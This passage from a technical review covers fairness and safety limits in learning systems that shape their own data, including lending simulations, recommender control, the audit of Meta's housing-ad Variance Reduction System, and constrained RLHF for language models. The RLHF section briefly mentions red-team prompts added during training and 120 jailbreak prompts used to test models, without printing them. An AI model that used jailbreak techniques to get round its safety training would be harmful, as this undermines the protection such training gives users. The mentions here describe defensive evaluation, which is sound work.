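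This is a primal-dual method with added exploration. Yin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, both the regret and the total excess disparity grow at most in proportion to

$$H^2\sqrt{m^3K},$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where $m$ is the number of features in the regression. Four times as many episodes therefore halve the average excess per episode.

With $H = 150$, as in one of the paper's experiments, and $m = 10$, the bound is uninformative for about the first 22 million episodes, even ignoring constants, because until then it exceeds the largest possible disparity. Each episode also begins with a new starting population, which a lender can get only in a simulator. Unlike cumulative violation, the total lets low-disparity episodes offset high-disparity ones.

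The proof also assumes that rewards, disparity and the probabilities of the next state are all linear in the same $m$ features. If people stopped applying once their group's acceptance rate fell below 30%, for example, the features would have to capture that sudden change, and someone would have to construct them before learning starts. In the experiments, a neural network learned approximately suitable features offline. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that real populations often violate the assumption, and they also tested R-TD3, a deep reinforcement learning method without a guarantee. R-TD3 puts all the weight on loss at the start of an episode and gradually shifts it to disparity.

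They simulated two groups whose qualification rates followed a model from evolutionary game theory. In one test, based on census data, the lender had to accept as many qualified people as possible while keeping acceptance rates similar across the groups. A classifier that balanced loss and disparity only for the current round drove the groups' qualification rates apart, and its acceptance gap grew over time. L-UCBFair and R-TD3 brought both groups to high qualification rates and had lower losses over the episode. In an artificial population where high acceptance rates lowered later qualification, L-UCBFair accepted less immediate reward and did better in the long run. R-TD3 also reduced disparity faster than the same method without a fairness term, but its total loss was higher.

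### Measuring the response by small experiments

Yan and Cao (2023), in *Zero-Regret Performative Prediction Under Inequality Constraints*, use a simpler description of how people respond. In their setting, deploying a model with parameters $\theta$ shifts every data record by an amount proportional to $\theta$:

$$z = z_0 + A\theta.$$

The record $z_0$ is what would have appeared at $\theta = 0$, and the unknown matrix $A$ measures the response. To estimate $A$, the algorithm deploys both $\theta_t$ and a copy with a random change, $\theta_t + u_t$, in each round and compares the data. The random change is a form of excitation. The video platform discussed earlier could use this method to estimate its feedback strength within a single round, without waiting for further retrainings.

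Yan and Cao aim for the performatively optimal model, so they include the model's influence on the data in the gradient. A primal-dual update enforces the limit. Over $T$ rounds, the regret against the best permitted model and the total violation both grow no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, the same rate as in problems where the data doesn't respond to the model. The algorithm needs about $2T + \sqrt{T}$ samples.

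The guarantee requires a limit that depends only on $\theta$ and that the engineer knows in advance. A portfolio manager's rule that no asset may exceed a fixed share of the investment meets both conditions. The platform's limit of 0.5 hours of viewing doesn't depend only on $\theta$, because viewing also depends on how people respond. The equivalent limit on the prediction is 0.4, but the engineer can't calculate it without knowing the feedback strength, which the algorithm is still estimating. A limit on a lender's acceptance gap has the same problem if applicants change their features in response to the model.

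The theorem also requires the loss to be strongly convex and the response to be linear and constant over time. The regret and violation totals include only the models $\theta_t$. Real people also face the altered copies, which could break the limit, and the bound would not include those violations.

In simulated regression and portfolio problems, the method performed almost as well as a version given $A$ from the start. A primal-dual method that did not account for the population's response did worse, and under strong feedback its average regret stopped falling. These simulations satisfied the linear-shift assumption exactly, so they do not show how the method performs when the assumption fails.

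### Searching for a fair cutoff

If a policy has only one number to choose, a lender can try many values and record how each performs. *Optimistic Feasible Search for Closed-Loop Fair Threshold Decision-Making* (Du, 2025) does this for a single cutoff applied to everyone. For each cutoff on a grid, the algorithm stores the average reward, the average amount by which the cutoff's results exceed each limit, and an error margin that shrinks as the cutoff is used more. It considers a cutoff feasible if the average excess plus the margin is at most zero, and picks the feasible cutoff with the highest average reward plus margin. If no cutoff is feasible, it picks the one with the smallest estimated violation.

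Despite its name, the method applies the limits conservatively. If two cutoffs both appear to be 1 percentage point inside the limit, one with an error margin of 0.5 points passes, but a less tested one with a margin of 3 points does not. The algorithm therefore tends to stay with cutoffs it has already tested, and it relies on occasional random choices to explore the rest.

Du tested it on two simulations built from real records, one of German loan applicants and one of American criminal defendants (the COMPAS data). The limits applied to the acceptance gap and the overall acceptance rate, which had to stay between 30% and 99%. The table shows cumulative violation over the whole run and average reward near the end.

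| Method | German Credit: violation, reward | COMPAS: violation, reward |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic Feasible Search | 31, 0.45 | 27, 0.76 |
| Primal-dual | 179, 0.39 | 161, 0.67 |
| No constraints | 622, 0.11 | 921, 0.14 |

The comparison seems partly unfair to the unconstrained method. A method that can choose any cutoff should be able to earn at least as much reward as one that must respect limits, but the unconstrained method earned a quarter as much on German Credit. It estimates its direction of improvement from a single noisy trial per round, so its high violation reflects slow learning as well as the absence of limits. The primal-dual baseline also has to learn from noisy rewards, and its settings were tuned with a small search.

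Du calculated that the best fixed cutoff within the limits accepts 98.8% of applicants on German Credit and 98.5% on COMPAS. When 98.8% of all applicants are accepted, the acceptance rates of two equal-sized groups can differ by at most 2.4 percentage points, so the cutoff almost satisfies the 2-point fairness limit automatically. The simulated feedback favours accepting nearly everyone, because accepting more of a group raises the share of high scorers among its later applicants. The test therefore provides little evidence about lending in which many applicants are bad risks.

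When Du made the limits conflict, by requiring a gap of at most 1 point and an acceptance rate between 35% and 85%, Optimistic Feasible Search fell behind the primal-dual method on German Credit, with a cumulative violation of 446 compared with 383. Its reward there was the same to four decimal places as under the looser limits, which suggests that it still accepted nearly everybody. On COMPAS it stayed ahead, with a violation of 441 compared with 477.

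The theory is only a sketch. Du states informally that cumulative violation grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds times the number of cutoffs, provided each fixed cutoff leads the population to its own steady state. But the algorithm switches between cutoffs, so the results it records for one cutoff may partly reflect earlier cutoffs. A full proof would have to show that these leftover effects fade fast enough.

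### Outcomes that the lender never sees

A lender can measure demographic parity from its own decisions. Other fairness limits depend on who would have repaid, which the lender learns only about the people it accepts. Equality of opportunity, for example, requires the same acceptance rate among qualified applicants in each group. Suppose 60 people in group A and 40 in group B would repay, and the lender accepts 54 and 20 of them. The true rates are 90% and 50%, but the lender knows only about the repayers it accepted, so both rates appear to be 100%.

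The method in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, called SELLF, fills in the missing outcomes with a prediction model. This creates a new error. For a limit on the gap in qualification rates, the measured gap is

$$\tilde\Delta = \Delta + \big(r_A\,\epsilon_A - r_B\,\epsilon_B\big),$$

where $\Delta$ is the true gap, $r$ is a group's rejection rate, and $\epsilon$ is the average amount by which the model overestimates repayment among those rejected. If the lender rejects half of group B and the model underestimates their repayment by 20 percentage points, group B seems 10 points less qualified than it is. To keep the true gap within 5 points, it is enough to keep both the measured gap and the error term within 2.5 points.

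The lender cannot observe the model's error on rejected people, so SELLF estimates it from accepted people who resemble them. If a type of applicant makes up 20% of rejections but only 5% of past acceptances, each accepted applicant of that type gets a weight of four. Large weights make the estimate unreliable, so the training objective penalises them. In practice, this leads the policy to accept some risky applicants to learn about them. The proof requires that everyone the policy might reject had some chance of acceptance under an earlier policy.

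The researchers compared SELLF with PPO, which ignores fairness, and with POCAR, a fairness method that had access to every true outcome. The limit on disparity was 0.05, and each lender, court or school started with a budget of 1,000.

| Simulation | PPO: disparity, final budget | POCAR with true outcomes | SELLF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 0.38, 1,625 | 0.05, 1,157 | 0.03, 1,246 |
| Bail | 0.09, 999 | 0.08, 920 | 0.05, 991 |
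| School admissions | 0.15, 1,220 | 0.12, 1,069 | 0.12, 1,132 |

In lending, ordinary POCAR, which measured fairness only among accepted people, had a disparity of 0.37, hardly better than PPO. SELLF met the limit, but its profit was about 60% lower than PPO's (246 above the starting budget, compared with 625). No method met the limit in school admissions, where group differences depended mostly on where students started and little on the admissions policy.

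A variant of SELLF rejected anyone whose chance of acceptance was below 25%, which violates the condition in the proof. It still kept disparity at 0.05 in lending and 0.02 in the bail simulation. This result matters because random acceptance is hard to defend in some settings, and Valdrighi and colleagues give the example of deciding bail by a coin toss.

### Recommender systems as controlled systems

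Like the video platform, any recommender system learns from behaviour that it has influenced. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes users, creators and the recommender as three connected dynamical systems.

Feedback between them can change who uses a platform. In one of their examples, a platform starts with 495 users from group 1 and 505 from group 2. In each round, it finds something to recommend for 40% of group 1 and 50% of group 2. Everyone else leaves, and new users join in proportion to the groups' present shares. If $q$ is group 1's share, then on average

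$$q_{k+1} = q_k - 0.1\,q_k\,(1 - q_k).$$

The share falls from almost a half to about 26% after 10 rounds and 11% after 20.

The same thing can happen to opinions. In a simple model, a number between 0 and 1 represents a user's opinion on a topic, and each recommendation moves it a tenth of the way towards the content shown. A recommender that shows supportive content to anyone above 0.5 and opposing content to everyone else moves a user from 0.51 to 0.94 in 20 steps, and another from 0.49 to 0.06. Replacing some recommendations with random content keeps opinions away from the extremes. In the model this reduces engagement, because users engage most with content that matches their opinion.

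A platform can often meet a limit with less loss of value by choosing when to act. Suppose a news site has 100 slots a day and must give political stories half of its slots over two days. On Monday, readers value a political story at 0.8 and a sports story at 0.5. On Tuesday, the values are 0.3 and 0.9. Splitting each day's slots equally between politics and sports gives a total value of 125. Showing only politics on Monday and only sports on Tuesday gives 170 and meets the same limit, but someone who visits only on Tuesday sees no political stories.

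A simple controller can aim for such a total without knowing the future. It compares the exposure a group has received so far with the amount it should have received by then, and adds a bonus to the group's items in proportion to the shortfall:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{relevance} + \gamma\,\big(\text{target so far} - \text{exposure so far}\big)_+.$$

Suppose a group should have had 400 views so far but has had only 250. With $\gamma = 0.001$, the shortfall of 150 views adds 0.15 to the score of each of its items, so an item with a relevance of 0.60 moves ahead of another group's item at 0.70. De Pasquale and colleagues report that engineers first used this rule as a heuristic and that later work derived it from constrained optimisation. The bonus is a Lagrange multiplier, and the rule is proportional control of total exposure, and therefore integral control of the exposure in each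 step. The rule is fast enough for a live platform because it only requires sorting the items at each request.

This controller can meet a target, but someone has to choose the target. De Pasquale and colleagues argue that a good target can raise long-run utility by keeping users and creators on the platform. In their example, two groups of 100 users each prefer creator 1, a group of 10 prefers creator 2, and almost nobody likes creator 3's work. A platform that maximises immediate value shows creator 2 only to the group of 10, which is about 5% of all users. Creators tend to leave if they reach less than 10% of users, and when creator 2 leaves, the small group's satisfaction drops from 0.9 to 0.2 per person.

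The effect on total utility is small. Suppose creators are certain to stay once they reach 10% of users. The platform then has to show creator 2's content to 11 people from one of the large groups, who each get a utility of 0.4 instead of 0.9. The large group loses 5.5 per round and the small group avoids losing 7, a net gain of 1.5 on a total of 182. In the published example, the chance of staying rises gradually around the 10% mark. If the platform shows creator 2's content to 12% of users, the creator stays with 88% probability, but the large group loses 7.6, which is more than the small group gains.

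The choice of limit matters more. Guaranteeing every creator 10% of users would also force the platform to show creator 3's work to 21 people, for an additional loss of about 19 per round. A guarantee proportional to how much users value each creator's work would protect creator 2 but give creator 3 almost no users. If creator 3 were the only source of a particular viewpoint, however, the platform might need the equal guarantee to limit polarisation.

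### The objection that the population models are assumptions

Nearly all the evidence in this area comes from simulated people, and the simulations disagree about what acceptance does to them.

| Simulation | Assumed effect of accepting more people |
|---|---|
| Lending, Valdrighi and colleagues | Raises scores on average if the chance of repaying is high enough, otherwise lowers them |
| Artificial population, Yin and colleagues | Lowers later qualification |
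| German Credit and COMPAS, Du | Raises the share of high scorers |
| School admissions, SELLF | Raises the chance of passing the next exam |

Changing one assumed number can reverse the advice. In the opening example, a loan to a borrower with a 75% chance of repaying raises their expected score by 19 points if repaying is worth 75 points, but lowers it by 9 points if repaying is worth only 37.5. In the second case, a lender that wants to help group B should reject these borrowers instead of accepting them.

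Yan and Cao's method and L-UCBFair learn how the population responds instead of assuming it. Both still assume the general form of the response, and both learn by trying policies on people. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can truly validate such methods without deploying them on real populations, which may be impractical and unethical.

Another approach is to plan with an approximate model and test the plan in a different one. Chen, Li and Zhang (2023), in *Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models*, do this for users who usually leave a service after it makes a mistake about them. They aim for participation in every group to approach 100%, because a limit on the gap between groups would also be met if everyone left. They plan with a simplified population model and test the plan in a more detailed simulator, where it outperformed methods that optimise one step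 at a time. This test guards against errors in the simplified model, although the researchers also designed the simulator.

A lender that evaluates a fairness rule on old data is also assuming that the population won't respond to the rule. Testing a policy under several plausible responses at least shows which conclusions depend on the model of that response. When Valdrighi and colleagues varied the reward for repaying, a small weight on fairness was always a mistake, but the smallest weight worth choosing tripled. A lender could therefore rule out a small weight, but would have to measure how real borrowers respond to set the weight. A limit on the decisions themselves is easier to check, and Meta has applied one to housing advertisements.

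## Meta's housing advertisements: a fairness limit in a deployed system

A landlord who advertises a flat on Facebook chooses an audience, such as adults in one city, and Meta's software then selects who in that audience sees it. On 21 June 2022 the United States sued Meta, alleging that its housing advertising discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, this was the government's first case against algorithmic bias under that law.

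The complaint covered both the tools advertisers used to choose an audience and Meta's own delivery of the advertisements. The Justice Department alleged that the delivery algorithms relied partly on sex and race to predict which advertisement was relevant to which user. As a result, the people who saw a housing advertisement differed from those the advertiser had targeted.

Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to a settlement, which the court approved on 27 June 2022. It paid a $115,054 penalty, the most the law then allowed. It also stopped offering housing advertisers a tool for finding users who resembled other users, and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which launched in January 2023.

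### What the system measures

The VRS compares an advertisement's eligible audience with its actual audience. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one advertisement on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is the part of that group that has seen this particular advertisement.

The comparison uses impressions, each of which is one display of an advertisement to one person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain that a group's eligible share is its share of all advertising impressions the eligible audience received in those 30 days. Heavy users therefore count for more. If an audience has equal numbers of men and women, but the men received 600,000 impressions and the women 400,000, the eligible shares are 60% and 40%.

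Let $e_g$ be the eligible share of group $g$ and $a_g$ its share of the impressions of this advertisement. The settlement's measure is

$$\text{Variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g |e_g - a_g|.$$

Suppose the eligible shares are 50% men and 50% women, and 40% of the advertisement's impressions go to men and 60% to women. The variance is $\tfrac12(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1$, or 10%. This is the smallest share of impressions that Meta would have to move between groups to match the eligible shares. It is a simple form of the earth mover's distance and differs from the variance used in statistics.

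Meta calculates the variance separately for sex and for race. It uses four groups for race (White, Hispanic, African American and other). If their shares are off by 8, 5, 5 and 2 percentage points, the variance is again 10%.

Users report their own sex, but Meta does not record their race. It estimates race from surnames and local census data, and assigns a user to a group if the estimated probability is above 50%. It then adds random noise to the group totals to stop anyone from working out an individual's race.

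The noise can be large compared with the limits. Guidehouse, the settlement's independent reviewer, had Meta process the same artificial data 30 times for its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023). The measured variance of one advertisement ranged from 2.9% to 26.3%, although its impressions never changed. Across all the artificial advertisements, the average variance was 6.7% with noise and 5.0% without it, so the noise tended to make Meta's results look worse than they were. It can also cause the VRS to treat a balanced audience as unbalanced while an advertisement is running.

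### How the loop adjusts an advertisement

Meta (2023) describes a feedback loop that runs throughout a campaign.

1. Once enough people have seen the advertisement, the VRS measures how its impressions divide by sex and estimated race.
2. It compares these shares with the eligible shares.
3. At each new chance to show the advertisement, a learned policy uses the latest measurement and limited information about the user to adjust the bid.
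4. The VRS measures the audience again and repeats the process.

The bid matters because advertisements compete in an auction for each chance to appear. The one with the highest total value wins:

$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{quality score}.$$

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose an advertisement has a bid of 2 and a quality score of 0.02, and the best rival has a total value of 0.14. If Meta predicts a 7% chance that a woman will click and a 5% chance that a man will, the advertisement's total value is 0.16 for the woman and 0.12 for the man. It wins the auction for the woman but loses the one for the man, although the advertiser targeted both equally.

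The VRS multiplies the bid by a factor. A factor of 1.3 for the man raises his total value to 0.15, so he sees the advertisement too. A factor of 0.8 for the woman instead lowers hers to 0.13, so neither of them sees it. Either change reduces the gap between men and women.

The policy receives a list of numbers that summarises the user, but not the user's sex or estimated race. It uses this list and the measured gaps to predict whether raising or lowering the bid would reduce variance. Meta trained the policy offline with reinforcement learning before using it in live auctions.

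Meta says that measurements reach the controller late and that an advertisement with few impressions gives the controller few chances to correct a gap. It also says that reducing the gap for one characteristic can conflict with reducing it for another. Meta does not say how often the VRS measures an advertisement's audience, but Imana and colleagues found that the system began to take effect after a few hours.

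### The targets and the independent review

In January 2023 Meta and the Justice Department agreed on the share of housing advertisements that must stay within each limit on variance. The targets rose in three stages during 2023 and then stayed fixed. The table gives the final targets and the May to August 2024 results from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

| Limit on variance | 300 or more impressions: target, result | More than 1,000 impressions: target, result |
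|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 90.2%, 93.7% | 91.7%, 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 78.3%, 86.3% | 84.5%, 89.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 80.1%, 83.8% | 81.0%, 85.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 56.8%, 64.0% | 61.0%, 68.8% |

Like a limit on the share of flights that leave a corridor, these targets do not restrict how badly the remaining cases fail. If equal numbers of men and women are eligible to see an advertisement, showing it only to men produces a variance of 50%, but this counts the same as a variance of 11%.

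Every four months, Meta had to send a compliance report to the Justice Department and to a consultancy, Guidehouse. Meta proposed Guidehouse and pays it, and the department accepted the choice. Guidehouse recalculated the variance of every advertisement from totals that Meta supplied, and its results matched Meta's exactly. It also created artificial data for 10 million users and 10,000 advertisements to test how Meta sampled audiences and estimated race.

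Some of Meta's choices affect the results slightly. When Guidehouse assigned race only at a probability above 60% instead of 50%, the share of artificial advertisements within the 10% limit rose from 78.6% to 80.5%. In the real data, some advertisements had small samples or inconsistent impression counts. Counting all of these as failures lowered the share within the 10% limit for race from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the target of 80.1%.

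Guidehouse verified compliance in each of its first five reports. The reports are good evidence that Meta calculated its results correctly, but weaker evidence that the underlying data were accurate. Guidehouse could not see records of individual impressions, and Imana and colleagues point out that it ran no test advertisements and received no information on costs.

### An outside test with real advertisements

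Imana and colleagues did their own test by buying advertisements and running each one twice, once declared as a housing advertisement, which turns on the VRS, and once undeclared. Because Meta requires advertisers to declare real housing advertisements, the researchers instead advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service.

Each copy had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours. The researchers built the audiences from North Carolina voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women. The two copies went to separate audiences so that they would not bid against each other. With six advertisements, separate tests for race and sex, and three repeats, there were 36 pairs.

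In all 18 pairs used to test variance by race, the variance was above 10% without the VRS and below 10% with it. With the VRS, it was below 5% in 15 of those pairs. There was less room to improve the variance by sex, which was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs without the VRS.

The researchers could not see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them by averaging the results of all advertisements run with the VRS. This method favours the VRS, since consistent results are always close to their own average. The better evidence is that the VRS gave six very different advertisements similar audiences. Black users received 60% to 65% of the hair product's impressions without the VRS and 43% to 44% with it, close to the 42% average across all advertisements.

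On average, advertisements with the VRS also reached 9.8% fewer people and cost 12.0% more per 1,000 people reached. The second figure largely follows from the first, because reaching 10% fewer people on a fixed budget raises the cost per person by about 11%. In four of the six comparisons for the hair product, the advertisement reached fewer people in both groups, so neither group gained from the smaller gap.

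The test was small and covered only one state. Because the two copies had different audiences, they may have faced different competition from other advertisers. The housing declaration could also affect delivery in other ways, in which case the VRS would not account for the whole difference.

Meta had also extended the VRS to employment and credit advertisements, for which the settlement set no targets. When the researchers declared the hair product advertisement as employment or credit, 55% to 60% of its audience was Black, much closer to the result without the VRS than to the housing result. The variance stayed above 10%. This comparison used only one advertisement, with three audiences, but it suggests the voluntary version is much weaker than the housing version.

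### Splitting the budget instead

Imana and colleagues compared the VRS with a simpler method: splitting the $20 budget equally into separate $5 campaigns for white men, white women, Black men and Black women. In most of the 36 comparisons, more people in each group saw the advertisement than with a single $20 campaign using the VRS. The cost per person was also lower.

The researchers present this as evidence that the VRS costs more than necessary, not as a finished replacement. Equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions, because one group may be more expensive to reach. Advertisers usually do not know the race of the people in their audience, and the settlement forbids Meta from letting housing advertisers target by race or sex, so Meta would have to divide the budget itself. It would also need to assign individual users to racial groups when delivering advertisements, which it designed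 the VRS to avoid.

### Meeting the targets without widening access

The variance formula counts impressions regardless of how many people receive them. Imana and colleagues describe an advertisement that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. Each sex receives 100 impressions, so if the eligible shares are equal, the variance is zero. They recommend measuring reach, the number of different people who see an advertisement.

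Because the formula uses only shares, a platform can also meet the limit by showing an advertisement to fewer people. Suppose men receive 600 impressions and women 400, and the eligible shares are equal. Either raising women's impressions to 600 or cutting men's to 400 reduces the variance from 10% to zero, but the cut, which researchers call levelling down, helps nobody. Imana and colleagues suggest adding a constraint that the VRS must not reduce the total number of impressions.

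Every advertisement above the minimum size counts equally towards the targets, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. Since 81% of advertisements must have a variance by race of at most 10%, the other 19% can exceed that limit. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect using a sample of about 33,000 political advertisements with 1.3 billion impressions. If the exempt 19% were the largest advertisements, they would account for 79% of the impressions.

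| Limit on variance by race | Advertisements that may exceed it | Their share of impressions, if chosen at random | Their share of impressions, if the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10% | 19% | 19% | 79% |
| At most 5% | 39% | 39% | 90% |

This calculation shows what the targets would permit. The researchers found no evidence that Meta favours small advertisers, and housing advertisements may vary less in size than political ones. Separate targets for small and large advertisements would remove the problem.

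Another concern is that the eligible shares depend on which advertisements Meta has recently shown. Suppose two equally large groups each receive a million impressions a month, and Meta then shows one of them half as many advertisements of every kind. That group's eligible share falls from 50% to 33%. The VRS would then aim to give it only a third of the impressions of each housing advertisement, and the measured variance could still be zero. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), an explainer based on the audit, recommends fairness goals that do not depend on earlier delivery.

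### Meta's position and the end of court oversight

In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023), Meta's vice president of civil rights presents the VRS as a way to make the people who see an advertisement more closely resemble those the advertiser targeted. Meta has acknowledged that its choice of baseline needs further discussion and that privacy and fairness can conflict. As of July 2026, Meta's page on the VRS had no updates after December 2023, so it contained no reply to the audit.

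Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. The Clearinghouse's copy of the court docket, last updated in November 2025, lists no filing after January 2023, and therefore no extension. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced whether oversight ended on schedule or whether Meta still applies the same targets. If oversight ended on schedule, the settlement no longer requires Meta to meet the targets, though the Fair Housing Act still applies.

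### A European duty to address feedback loops

The settlement sets binding numerical targets for one company, whereas Article 15 of the EU AI Act will apply to many companies but gives no formula or threshold for bias. It requires developers of high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after release to remove the risk that biased outputs affect later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and to take suitable measures against any such feedback loops.

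This duty does not apply yet. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to take effect from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744. According to the law firm Cooley, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, such as medical devices. The main reason for the first delay was that the technical standards companies need to show compliance were not ready.

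Article 15 clearly applies to a lender that keeps retraining on the repayments of people it accepted, but this duty seems not to cover a lender that never retrains, even if its fixed cutoff gradually traps customers at scores it rejects.

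## Applying these methods to language models

Whether a chatbot's reply is harmful is a matter of judgement, unlike the variance of an advertisement's audience, which anyone with Meta's totals can calculate. Developers who want to limit harm therefore first train a second model to score how harmful each reply is.

### Constrained training from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses from a language model, a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer, and the language model then trains to earn high predicted scores. A single score mixes helpfulness with harmlessness, and the two can conflict, since a refusal may be harmless but useless. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, therefore asked people to judge them separately. Their reward model $R(x,y)$ scores how helpful response $y$ is to prompt $x$. Their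 cost model $C(x,y)$ scores harm, with positive values for harmful responses and negative values for harmless ones. The language model is the policy $\pi$, and training solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big]\le\tau.$$

Dai and colleagues wanted the cost of every response to be at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily ensure that, so they limited the average cost and used the threshold $\tau$ to make the limit stricter. They solved the problem with the primal-dual loop described earlier.

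The feedback here is a slow loop. The model writes responses, is trained on their scores, and then writes the next batch. After each round of training, crowdworkers labelled responses from the latest model, and the researchers fitted new reward and cost models to the labels. From the second round on, the researchers also attacked the model and added the prompts that had worked. There is no fast loop, because each conversation ends after one response.

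Three rounds of Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B, a small open model, cut the share of harmful responses to the evaluation prompts from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human evaluators also found the final model more helpful than the original. None of the seven fixed cost weights the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100, balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the multiplier did. However, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit.

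### Making the last model converge

Primal-dual training can oscillate, which is a problem because developers deploy the last model it produces. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, illustrate this with an example in which updates to one variable aim to increase the product of two variables and updates to the other aim to decrease it. With a step size of 0.1, each pair of ordinary updates multiplies the distance from the solution by 1.005, so after 1,000 pairs the distance is about 145 times as large.

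Their optimistic method uses a prediction of the next gradient. In their language-model test, the logarithm of the multiplier moves in proportion to

$$2g_t - g_{t-1},$$

where $g_t$ is the latest excess of average cost over the limit. If the excess was 1.0 in the last step and is 0.6 now, the update uses 0.2 instead of 0.6, so the multiplier slows its rise before the violation has gone. Over many steps these updates add up to the running total of violations plus the latest violation, apart from a constant. The method is therefore proportional-integral control, the remedy that Stooke and colleagues used for robots, applied to the logarithm of the multiplier.

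Li and colleagues prove that the latest policy and multiplier approach their best values at a geometric rate if the developer can set the probability of every response directly. The proof requires Slater's condition, bounded scores and a starting model that gives every response a probability above some fixed minimum. For a neural network, they prove only that training ends within a distance of the optimum that depends on estimation errors and on that minimum probability. A response of 100 words, each with a probability of one half, has a probability below $10^{-30}$, so the bound may be very loose for real text.

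One experiment compared the optimistic method with the ordinary one on Alpaca-7B, using about 27,000 prompts and the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The step size was deliberately set large enough to make the ordinary method unstable. The optimistic method ended with a higher average reward and a lower average cost. Because the same two models were used for both training and grading, the test shows better optimisation of the scores but does not show whether the responses did less harm.

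### A fixed penalty on the excess

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, stop updating the multiplier and instead maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R\big] - \lambda\,\max\big(0,\ \mathbb{E}[C]-\tau\big)$$

with a constant $\lambda$. Unlike an ordinary penalty, this one charges only for the part of the average cost above the limit. In the earlier drone example, an ordinary penalty led to either fast or careful flying on every flight. With the new penalty, any $\lambda$ above 4/3 makes flying fast one time in three the best choice, which meets the limit of one violation exactly.

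Their theorem covers the policy that maximises this objective, but does not guarantee that training finds it. If rewards are at most $R_{\max}$ and $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$, the maximising policy exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$ and earns at least as much as the best policy within the limit. With rewards of up to 10 and $\lambda = 30$, the possible excess is 0.33, which is large for a cost that runs from 0 to 1. The proof also assumes that the best permitted policy has a non-negative average reward. If rewards can be as low as $-R_{\max}$, $\lambda$ has to be twice as large.

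Pandit and colleagues also replaced the cost model. Safe RLHF's cost model learns partly from comparisons between pairs of responses. Even when both responses are harmless, the comparison pushes up the cost of the slightly less harmless one. For $k$ responses there are $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. In Pandit and colleagues' example, about five responses are enough to give a safe one a positive cost. The old model also seemed to react to keywords, and it classed a reply that told a novelist to call a locksmith as unsafe. They trained the new model on 2,500 responses that people had labelled safe or unsafe.

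Human evaluators compared responses from the new language model and Safe RLHF's model on 1,172 prompts. Counting ties as half, they preferred the new model's 59% of the time for harmlessness and 54% of the time for helpfulness. The researchers also tested both models on 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get round a model's training. The new language model gave 106 safe responses, compared with 22 from Safe RLHF's. But the new cost model graded these responses, which favours the new language model because it was trained against that cost model.

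These comparisons changed the cost model and the penalty together, so they don't show which change helped. In a separate test with the new cost model, a fixed penalty of 30 made every response score as safe but made many less helpful. A multiplier that varied between 3 and 10 left many jailbreak responses unsafe. Because 30 is much larger than 10, the difference could be due to the penalty's size as well as to its being fixed.

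### Finding the multiplier without retraining

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leave the language model as it is. For each prompt, the model writes several responses, and the system returns the one with the highest value of $R - \lambda C$. The only number to find is $\lambda$, which minimises

$$D(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{y}\, e^{(R(x,y)-\lambda C(x,y))/\beta}\Big] + \lambda\tau.$$

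The responses $y$ come from the original model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the new policy close to that model. The slope of $D$ is the limit $\tau$ minus the average cost of the best policy at that $\lambda$. This average cost never rises as $\lambda$ increases, so a computer can find the right $\lambda$ by repeatedly halving the search range. The researchers used 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each.

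The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B when it chooses among 20 responses.

| Limit on average cost | Multiplier | Average cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | None | Not achievable |

The multiplier grows tenfold as the limit tightens from −4.25 to −4.50 because the method can only choose among responses the original model writes. If none of those responses meets the limit, no multiplier can make the method satisfy it.

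Chittepu and colleagues prove that the estimated multiplier is close to the right one with high probability, given enough prompts and responses. However, the constants in the bound are so large that, with rewards of up to 5 and $\beta = 1$, it takes more than $10^{18}$ responses per prompt to bring one of the error terms below a tenth of the largest cost. The measured costs in the table are therefore better evidence than the theorem. The theory also covers only the choice between complete responses, so the multiplier is a heuristic for methods that steer the model word by word.

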